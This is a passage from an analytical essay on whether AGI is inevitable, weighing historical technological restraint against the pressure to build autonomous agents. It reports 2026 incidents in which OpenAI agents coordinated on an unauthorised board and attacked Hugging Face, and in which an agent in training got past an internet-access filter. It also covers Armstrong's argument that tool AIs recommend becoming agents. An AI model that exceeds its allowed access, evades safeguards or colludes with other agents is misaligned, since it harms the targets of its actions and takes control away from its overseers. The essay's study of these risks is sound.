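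Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody else publishes the idea, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. With a yearly chance of 3%, it is 54%. An ordinary idea that its discoverer abandons is therefore more likely than not to stay undiscovered for two decades. The estimate assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. Clancy doubts this, because a missed discovery may become easier to make as knowledge around it grows, or harder as researchers move on to other things.

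However, Clancy also concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and several of the world's richest companies are openly pursuing AGI. The low rates for ordinary ideas are a good objection to the claim that all technology follows a fixed path, but a poor one to the claim that another company would take OpenAI's place.

Even if every important invention had several inventors, people might still be able to stop an invention. Bell and Gray both wanted to make a telephone, and no government was trying to prevent them. Gray's work suggests that the world would have had telephones without Bell, but we can't infer from it how long a ban would have lasted if governments had inspected workshops and punished anyone who made a telephone.

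*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to Mechanize, also disputes the evidence from separate civilisations. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but did not harness them to carts. Drago's more serious complaint is that Barnett and colleagues begin with a thesis about technology in general and end with one about technologies that give a decisive advantage. If the only sign that a technology was decisive is that somebody built it, no example could count against the second thesis. This is a fair criticism of how they treat the past, but it has less force for AGI, because people can judge the likely rewards in advance, and hardly anyone doubts that an AGI its owners could control would be extremely valuable to them.

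### The case for restraint

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks economic forces are weaker than determinists suppose. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that the world pursues very few of the technologies open to it. Nobody builds a machine that would only harm its owner, and an AGI that would probably destroy the world when asked to do something is such a machine. People might still build one by mistake, but they would have no economic incentive to do so. Grace recognises that this argument fails if developers are wrong about the danger, or if the harms arrive long after the benefits.

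Her other argument is that people have slowed even very valuable technologies. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Other delays happened without a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. This delay counts against the view that invention quickly follows once the prerequisites are in place, but it isn't a case of restraint, since nobody was trying to prevent penicillin.

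Grace also thinks that people worried about AI hold plans to slow it down to a different standard than plans to design it well. They spent a decade and a half working on how to design a godlike AI that would save the world, then dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious. She suspects they treat any economic pressure as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) draws lessons from this work. Challenge trials might have brought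 Covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives, but the first challenge trial of a Covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods.

Korzekwa attributes this kind of caution to social norms backed by enforceable rules, and to the incentives of regulators, who are blamed if they approve something harmful but not if they block something good. His main doubt is whether those who held back had much to gain themselves. A faster vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the world, but Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling it two months earlier. A company with a working AGI would probably find it easier to collect the rewards.

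Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has surveyed the widest range of cases. His essay on the history of restraint, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He has compiled a longer list of about 160 possible cases, many of which need further investigation.

Both sides cite nuclear weapons as evidence. Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it, while Maas points out that most of the 31 to 38 countries that considered or began a programme abandoned it. Both are right, but the example favours the determinists, because a technology gets built even if only one country builds it. Maas's stronger example is Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it, but a country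 that already had ordinary hydrogen bombs would have gained little from it.

### Four cases

The table compares four technologies that people have tried to hold back. The figures for the rewards of nuclear power and geoengineering come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Reward for going ahead | Can others see it? | Who could do it? | How long did restraint hold? |
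|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for a country with nuclear weapons | With difficulty, since vaccine factories use similar equipment | Most industrial countries | Since 1969 in the United States; not at all in the Soviet Union |
| Heritable genome editing | Small in the short run | Only if somebody discloses it | A skilled team with access to a fertility clinic | About six years before the first births |
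| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Easily | Dozens of countries | Decades, but only in some countries |
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, spread across the world | Easily, at full scale | Any large country | Since 1974 |

#### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile them. Moral horror and the fear that such weapons would spread helped to bring about the treaty. So did the weapons' limited usefulness, because germs are hard to aim and the great powers already had a more reliable deterrent. The weapons also had no commercial market.

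The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then enlarged its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the real source in 1992. Korzekwa says Soviet biological weapons are the best example he can think of where a government secretly did something most people considered unethical.

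For someone who hopes to ban AGI, this is the most discouraging of the four cases. These weapons offered only modest benefits and provoked strong revulsion, yet the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's two most powerful members, violated it from the start until the Soviet collapse. The treaty may still have done some good, because it set a norm that most governments appear to follow, and no country has since used these weapons on a large scale in war. As Bostrom noted, people can have a capability without using it. That offers little reassurance about AGI if, as people who worry about losing control of it believe, the danger begins when somebody switches it on.

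#### Heritable genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes pass to the person's descendants. The editing tool CRISPR, which scientists first used in human cells in early 2013, made such changes cheap and fairly precise. Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Grace notes that this restraint arose without explicit coordination, even though a country might have expected to become more competitive by allowing such pregnancies.

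In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create twin girls from edited embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV rely on to enter human cells. Chinese authorities confirmed that another woman was pregnant with a third edited child. Other scientists, including many in China, condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

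The benefit was small even in the best case, since fertility clinics already had safer ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. Barnett and colleagues could fairly add that genetic enhancement, like cloning, would take a generation to give a country any advantage. Still, a weak incentive was enough for one determined person to break the norm. The public learned of it because he wanted recognition, and someone who preferred secrecy might have escaped notice for years.

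Punishment still had a purpose, because the harm was limited to a few people and the norm could survive. A ban on AGI may have less room for failure. Korzekwa argues that regulation of AI in general could work as well as nuclear regulation and still be inadequate, because two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, while a single powerful AI might endanger everybody.

#### Nuclear power

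Nuclear power is one technology that has been delayed. At first, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost per kilowatt of building plants by a constant fraction, as is usual for a new technology. Starting around 1970, public opposition and stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Korzekwa estimates that safety oversight made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Costs rose far more gradually in France. Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants.

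Delays in building nuclear plants led to further delays, even without a ban on research. Fewer plants meant less experience and fewer small experiments with new designs, so the technology improved more slowly and utilities had less reason to build. Accidents such as those at Chernobyl and Fukushima hardened opposition, and opponents still cite them.

The same mechanism could slow AI if rules kept companies from selling their systems, but it would probably be weaker because a company can develop a dangerous AI without selling it to many people. Countries also made different choices about nuclear power. French and American rules differed, and countries that gave up nuclear power could not stop others from building plants. Giving it up cost them money, but they could burn other fuels and were not exposed to attack or conquest as a result. A country that gave up AGI while its rivals went ahead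 might have no substitute and might be exposed to those dangers.

#### Solar geoengineering

Aircraft could spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts dates the proposal to 1974, and Korzekwa estimates that a programme would cost $1–10 billion a year. The benefits could be a thousand times as large, yet no government has started a programme. Climate scientists and environmental groups have opposed even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe. So few experiments have been done that researchers still lack the evidence that might resolve this concern.

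A taboo like this can depend on very few people. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric scientist, published a paper that took solar geoengineering seriously, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. The taboo on deployment has outlasted the one on research, but it may come under more pressure later. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology yet, because it would take effect within months or years and the harm from warming is not yet very great. A country that paid for the aircraft would also share the benefits with the whole world.

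### How far the cases apply to AGI

The rule proposed by Barnett and colleagues applies when whoever goes first gets a quick, exclusive and enormous reward. None of the four technologies offered one, so they do not refute the rule. They do show that fear and regulation often outweigh smaller rewards, even ones worth billions of dollars. How far this applies to AGI depends on whether its first builder would gain an overwhelming advantage, which people who study the race between developers dispute.

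Maas is cautious about the comparison. According to Verfassungsblog, countries have found it easier to give up a technology when it took a long time to develop and had an uncertain payoff, when it produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. AI companies, by contrast, already sell their products, and several compete with each other.

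AI companies train their most advanced systems in enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory or a fertility clinic. But Korzekwa notes that an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. A nuclear plant, by contrast, is recognisable early in its construction.

### Selection bias in both lists

The examples each side cites don't show how often restraint works, because each side's way of choosing them favors its own view. Determinists tend to start with inventions that exist, such as the three famous failures of suppression chosen by Barnett and colleagues, while advocates of restraint tend to start with ones that don't, such as the strep A vaccines on Grace's list.

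Maas thinks the bias mostly makes people underestimate how often technologies have been held back. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, but a technology that nobody built gets little attention or leaves no public record at all. When people do hear about a cancelled project, they often assume that it could never have worked and that governments would have raced to build it if it could.

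That assumption is sometimes right, which makes the list of restrained technologies too long. Maas includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme of the 1980s to develop thinking machines, which the Pentagon's research agency cut in the early 1990s. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes it as a billion-dollar failure to achieve its own goals. If so, its cancellation is evidence that governments stop paying for things that don't work, not that they would give up an AI that did.

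The passage of time also biases the count. Somebody may yet clone a person or cool the planet, and that technology would then move from the list of those held back to the list of those built. Technologies move the other way much less often, because people rarely forget how to make something. The determinist case will therefore look stronger the longer historians wait to count, even if most bans last for a century.

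For a fairer test, historians could pick a past date, list every technology that experts then thought feasible, valuable and dangerous, and see what share had been built 20 or 50 years later. They would also have to record how hard anyone had tried to prevent each one. AI Impacts has investigated only three cases in any depth and has published a longer list of ones that are merely plausible. The evidence so far is enough to reject the view that people never hold back a valuable technology, but not to estimate the probability that they would hold back AGI.

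### Who gains from the idea of inevitability

AI Now argues that talk of AGI gives the industry a "veneer of inevitability", because it suggests that if one company does not build AGI, another will. Companies can use the prospect of AGI to raise money for ever larger data centres, and governments can use it as an excuse not to regulate existing systems. The promised benefits also help to excuse present harms. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who defended building more data centres despite their effect on the climate because he thought AGI had the best chance of solving climate change.

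AI Now also blames people who warn that AGI could cause human extinction. In its view, they make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the belief that the United States must reach AGI before China. Its case rests partly on doubts about the technology, citing a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has advanced a lot since then, so the survey is now weak evidence.

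The industry's interest in the claim does not depend on that survey. The essay by Barnett and colleagues ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Drago finds this inconsistent, because people who believed that full automation was bound to happen would have no need to recruit anyone. But Barnett and colleagues claim only that full automation is inevitable, not that its timing is fixed, so they can consistently hire people to bring it about sooner and to make sure that Mechanize profits from it. They can't consistently tell an engineer that the choice of job makes no difference, since they want to hire engineers to change the timing.

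People have also described older products as inevitable once they had succeeded. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of the household refrigerator, which could have burned natural gas. It uses an electric motor because the electricity industry influenced what consumers bought, not because electricity was bound to win. The example is better evidence about designs than about capabilities, because households would have had cold food either way and Bostrom's conjecture concerns only whether people obtain the capability.

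AI Now gives good reasons to want evidence from someone other than the companies, but showing that they profit from a belief does not show that it is false.

### The pauses of 2026

Leading AI companies held back some of their own work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its latest models. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days after that run started, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

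Anthropic took similar steps. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) that the company had a new model on sale by 22 September.

These delays were brief. Neither company gave up a capability it had meant to develop, and both soon released new models. The pauses do contradict the extreme view that competition makes it impossible for a company to pause for any reason. But a company loses little by pausing for two weeks if its rivals are months behind or dealing with similar failures.

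In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for something more lasting, in three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may find dangers that would justify a slowdown, but they don't slow development on their own. The other two steps could limit its speed, but they depend on other companies and governments.

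ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) that Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, although his own company had delayed a model. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). The essay shows that the head of one leading company believes the pace is a matter of choice, but not that enough others will choose as he does.

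OpenAI's later decisions went further than its first pause. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to limit its internet access. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in additional safeguards.

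Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. Shelving it is a larger concession than a two-week pause, particularly as Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

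A company that withholds a model from its customers has still built it, though, and can use it. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). An AGI that escaped from a laboratory would be dangerous even if nobody had ever sold access to it.

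OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, since customers might not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and the company might be liable for any damage it caused. The late September pause was about two weeks old on 7 October, too short to count as lasting restraint. Stronger evidence of such restraint would be a company keeping a profitable model off the market, and stopping work on its successor, even though the model had passed the company's own tests and rivals were selling theirs.

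## Why the AGI that gets built might be an agent

The danger in the original argument comes from agents, so the inevitability premise holds both that somebody will build AGI and that this AGI, or at least one of several, will carry out its own plans instead of reporting them to people. Karnofsky expected the opposite in 2012.

### Why Karnofsky expected tools

Karnofsky wrote that a tool AGI was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He argued, in part, that existing software already worked this way. Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka calculated answers and showed them to a user. Some programs could also act, but they didn't have to. Watson, which IBM built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on the show, but it could instead list its best candidates with a score for each.

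He also argued that programmers can usually replace the step that executes an action with one that reports it. The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes both arguments at length before rejecting the conclusion. Programmers can also make the opposite change, as Tallinn had suggested, so the argument shows that a tool AGI is possible but not that it is likely. Which version people build will depend on what they gain from each.

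Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky had noticed only the software that interacts with people. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human approval, and nobody replaces a factory robot with a bracelet whose lights show a worker how to move. In Yudkowsky's view, programmers design software to take human advice only when the advice is worth the trouble, which is seldom. One exception is theorem-proving software, where a person may suggest the route of a proof for the program to follow.

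This is a good objection to Karnofsky's sample, but a fuel controller is a poor model for an AGI because it follows a narrow rule and does not compare plans. In the examples on both sides, engineers leave people out of small, repetitive decisions, but people have usually wanted to see the answer to a broad question before acting on it. An AGI could answer broad questions, so the issue is whether people would still want to approve its answers once approval became slow and expensive.

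### Speed and the cost of people

Having a person approve each decision is already too slow in some businesses. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give the example of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. A trading program also improves when it can draw on more kinds of knowledge, because market prices quickly reflect whatever other traders know. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore expect financial firms to adopt most advances towards AGI soon after they appear, with little opportunity for people to vet the decisions.

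Gwern explains the pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process can speed up when one of its steps stays slow. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the software improves. In this example, a person takes one minute to check each of an AI's decisions:

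| Time the AI needs | Total with the check | Gain from removing the check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.1 times as fast |
| 54 seconds | 1.9 minutes | 2.1 times as fast |
| 5.4 seconds | 1.09 minutes | 12 times as fast |

The checker works at the same pace throughout, but barely slows the firm in the first case and takes away most of its speed in the last. But this calculation matters only where a delay of minutes is important. A day of deliberation adds almost nothing to a drug trial that lasts years, so a company that uses AI to choose which drugs to test could easily keep a person in charge.

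War is more like trading. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an American plan to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where they must order each attack, to "on the loop", where they watch and intervene if something goes wrong. A weapon that its operators can only interrupt is an agent. Some missile-defence systems already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. According to Gwern, by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

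People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", players consult chess programs during the game. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders, while later players mostly picked among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. If human checkers make the results worse, a firm has a reason to drop them even if it is in no hurry. Removing them can be a small change by then. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention robots that point out snipers to soldiers, and observe that if the soldiers always shoot where the robot points, giving it a gun only removes a formality.

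Saving on wages is a more ordinary reason to automate. A firm will replace a worker with a machine that does the job almost as well for less than the worker's salary. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that narrow AI often needs a major redesign for each new task, and that an AGI able to learn new jobs would avoid this expense. As firms automate routine work, the remaining work requires flexibility, so a general system becomes more valuable.

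But this is a better argument for building AGI than for making it an agent, because tools save labour too. If a tool lets one person do the work of ten, the firm saves 90% of its wages, and an agent could save only the remaining 10%. An agent is worth much more when supervisors are scarce. Gwern gives the example of the US Air Force, which has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

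Some people might release an agent for reasons unrelated to business. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller's point that a person who is dying, or losing a war, might rationally free a dangerous AGI if it offered even a small chance of survival. They add that some designers may believe an advanced mind ought to have more freedom. Such people may be rare, but the premise holds if just one of them has an AGI.

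### Whether agents are also more intelligent

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run should learn more than one that passively receives data.

A program that chooses its own questions can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose it must find the point between 0 and 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". If it learns from randomly placed examples, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the point to within 0.001. If it can choose its questions, it can ask about the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat. Ten questions are then enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε when they are random and with log(1/ε) when the program chooses them, where ε is the permitted error. Gwern cites this result from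 research on active learning, in which a program selects the examples it learns from. The gains are usually smaller in practice. For experiments that compare several treatments, Gwern mentions improvements of 50% or more over simple designs.

Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. It first learned to predict human players' moves from a database of games. It then played against itself, which raised it from professional to superhuman strength and led it to positions that had never appeared in a human game. A robot arm similarly needs practice, because a collection of random arm movements would probably include no successful grips, and a program that studied only those movements would have no success to learn from.

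Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the agent is any better, and it ignores practical difficulties. Gwern concedes that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power to train, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

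A bigger problem is that much of the agency in Gwern's examples stays inside the computer. Gwern counts attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input, as a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool could take any number of such actions and still leave every decision about the outside world to people. Developers can even train a system as an agent and sell it as a tool. AlphaGo, for example, learned by playing, but it can show its preferred move to a human player and let the player decide.

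Developers would find it harder to build an AGI that isn't an agent if the system had to experiment on the world to learn. An AI that discovers things by running code, searching the web or operating laboratory equipment must be able to act, at least during training. A person could approve every experiment, but that would slow the learning down, just as having a person check every trade slows down trading.

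Products that learn from their users further blur the distinction between tools and agents. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. Its engineers then switched to reinforcement learning, which accounts for how each recommendation changes the viewer's later behaviour, and one of them called the result "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". Gwern suspects that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is really an agent. Google presumably tests variations of Maps on the public and keeps those that increase use. The directions Maps gives also change the traffic it later measures.

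### Tools that recommend agents

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on *Racing to the Precipice*, described another way a tool might lead to an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. The most powerful of those resources is the AI itself, so for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it. The more intelligent the AI, the better this plan becomes. This step doesn't have to be explicit in the plan, which might create an agent as a side effect or lead the owner to consult the AI so often that the owner ends up acting on the AI's behalf.

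Armstrong called this a "somewhat weaker argument" than a similar one about other AI designs. One reader objected that a tool with a limited task doesn't need such a plan, since Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu to someone who asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop does not prevent it from suggesting a plan that makes it an agent. Each is right about some requests, since a person who wants a route gains nothing from an agent, but one who wants to run a profitable company might gain a great deal. Armstrong admitted that he had shown only that the argument works in a toy example, and that working out how far it extends to real systems would be a much longer project.

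Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on the tool having a hidden desire to act, since the same advice would be just as good coming from a consultant. The owner can refuse it unless the tool conceals what its plan would do. So the argument mostly shows why ambitious people would choose agents, probably with encouragement from their own tools.

### Prediction and services

One critic of Gwern's essay accepts that people will build agents but disputes where their intelligence comes from. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge fixed collection of text, then adjust it to follow instructions. According to this critic, prediction took 99.9% of the computation behind models such as GPT-3.5. The critic calls the predictor an "intelligence forklift" and the later adjustment a light adapter that makes it useful. On this view, training on fixed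 data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, and agents are one specialised use of the trained model.

If that is right, Gwern was wrong to think that the most intelligent systems would have to learn as agents. But the inevitability premise becomes easier to defend, because anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent with little extra work. A short program prompts the model for a plan, carries out the next step, gives the model the result and prompts it again. Gwern had thought the idea of a tool behaving like an agent was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3 proved able to imitate agents after learning only to predict text. The 99.9% figure is also old, and by 2026 OpenAI was planning reinforcement learning runs as major projects, so the adapter may no longer be so light.

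*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a more complete alternative to the single powerful agent. Drexler argues that researchers had pictured advanced AI as a mind pursuing goals because they borrowed an idealised model of human decision-makers. He expects a growing collection of AI services instead, each performing some kind of task. One service could develop new services, so the collection might eventually do everything an AGI could, and keep improving, without any single system in charge. Companies could sell agents too, but progress would not depend on them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* sums up Drexler's question as what would happen if future AI looked much like today's, only better, with Google Translate as the example.

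Bostrom had objected to a similar idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Gwern quotes. He argued that a modern economy contains so many tasks that nobody could write special software for all of them, and some of the tasks would change before the work was finished. Software that learned new tasks by itself would be far more useful, and it would require general intelligence. Drexler answers that a service for developing services could do this. So far, events have favoured Bostrom on this point, since the same language model can translate, write code and answer legal questions, and developers did not need a separate product for each.

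A single general model can still be one of Drexler's services if it completes a task and stops. His account is good evidence that an AGI need not be an agent, but weaker evidence that nobody will build an agent, since a customer with access to a full range of services could connect them into a system that pursued a goal of its own.

### RAND's comparison

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for RAND, estimates how much an economy would lose by limiting AI to tools. It compares two imaginary futures from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps workers and researchers but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI agents do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can create as many as their computers will support.

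Output Y depends on physical capital K, the level of technology A and the amount of labour:

- Tool World: Y = Kᵅ(AL)¹⁻ᵅ
- Agent World: Y = Kᵅ[A(L + ωN)]¹⁻ᵅ

Here L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many people's work each agent does. Sytsma sets α, the share of income that goes to capital, at 0.35. If agents doubled the effective supply of labour while capital and technology stayed the same, output would be multiplied by 2⁰·⁶⁵, a rise of about 57%. Firms would invest part of the extra output in machines and computers, and the computers would support more agents.

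Agents also speed up research. In both worlds, more research improves technology, but further improvements get harder as knowledge accumulates. AI makes each human researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive in Tool World. In Agent World, each AI researcher does the work of 1 to 20 people, and the number of AI researchers grows with computing power. Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations that drew them from wide ranges.

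| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy is 3.55 times as large as Tool World's by 2045, but a minority of simulations with explosive growth pull this average up. An economy growing at Agent World's median rate would be only about 65% larger than one growing at Tool World's median rate. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grows faster because the agents are few and inefficient. The number of agents a given amount of computing power can support matters more than any other uncertain factor.

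Sytsma also found that a few agents bring little benefit. Growth improved only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but by 2045 annual growth was about 30 percentage points higher in economies where agents made up at least 90%. If that is correct, a country that cautiously allowed some agents would remain under pressure to allow more.

These results come largely from the assumptions, as Sytsma acknowledges. The number of people limits growth in Tool World by definition, and Agent World removes that limit. Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe and perfect substitutes for human workers, and that the economy adapts to them without unemployment or political resistance. Sytsma presents the figures as an upper bound on the benefits of agents, not as a forecast.

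Sytsma's comparison is also an imperfect test of Karnofsky's idea, because Tool World has only narrow AI while Agent World has AGI. The two worlds differ in how general the AI is as well as in whether it acts by itself. Karnofsky had in mind a tool that was also an AGI. Such a tool might design a researcher's experiments, interpret the results and write the papers, which could make the researcher ten times as productive instead of 1.9 times at most. The number of people would still eventually limit such an economy, but at a much higher level. Some of the 3.8-point difference in average growth therefore comes from general intelligence, and there is no way to work out from the study how much.

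The size of the gain also doesn't settle what a society should choose. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be the better choice up to 2045 if its safety and other benefits were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual output, depending on attitudes to risk. A government that took the danger of extinction seriously might value those benefits at more than that, but a company that would collect the profits from agents and bear only a small part of the danger would have much less reason to choose Tool World.

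### How the predictions have fared

The first widely used language models looked like tools because they answered questions on almost any subject and left any action to the user. In April 2023, West asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how the 2012 predictions had turned out, in a post titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*

One respondent thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI was much more general than supporters of tools had expected but had hardly any agency. This respondent would have expected such general ability to require agency. Another replied that companies were heading towards agents by default and that only coordination would stop them. This second respondent promised to admit being very wrong if, five years later, nobody had coordinated to prevent agents and the leading systems were still "basically autocomplete", unable to take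 long series of actions without people.

The five years end in 2028, but the leading systems have already changed too much for the respondent to lose. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released the month before West asked the question. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, over 270 times as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its measured length, so these figures do not mean that anyone can safely leave the model alone for two working days.

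Companies now leave large numbers of agents to work on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other attacked Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability, so the incident is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. But it is hard to describe them as tools that report a plan and wait.

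Agents now also do some of the work of building AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. At OpenAI, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). If people are still involved mainly because agents need help, they will probably be less involved as agents improve.

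Karnofsky was therefore right that software could become very general before it became an agent, which many of his opponents had not expected. His prediction about what would be normal has been less accurate. Companies began turning language models into agents soon after the models became useful, and they now compete on how well the agents work. People still disagree about whether any existing system is an AGI, so the prediction could still come true literally, but the trend is against it. Gwern was right about the economic pressure and partly right about intelligence, since reinforcement learning has improved models that first learned by prediction.

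Karnofsky also pointed out that some programs could run either as tools or in an "agent mode", as today's language models can. A person can ask a model how to fix a program, or give it control of a computer and tell it to make the fix. "Tool" and "agent" now describe how people use a model more than what kind of model it is. Customers may therefore turn a general-purpose tool into an agent within days of its release.

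### Profitable, but not necessary

There is much better evidence that people will want agents than that every AGI must be one. Speed, wages and scarce supervisors are reasons to prefer an agent to a tool AGI, so they matter only if a tool AGI is also possible. Gwern's argument about intelligence comes closest to showing that agency is necessary, but it applies mainly to training, and language models acquired much of their ability without acting as agents.

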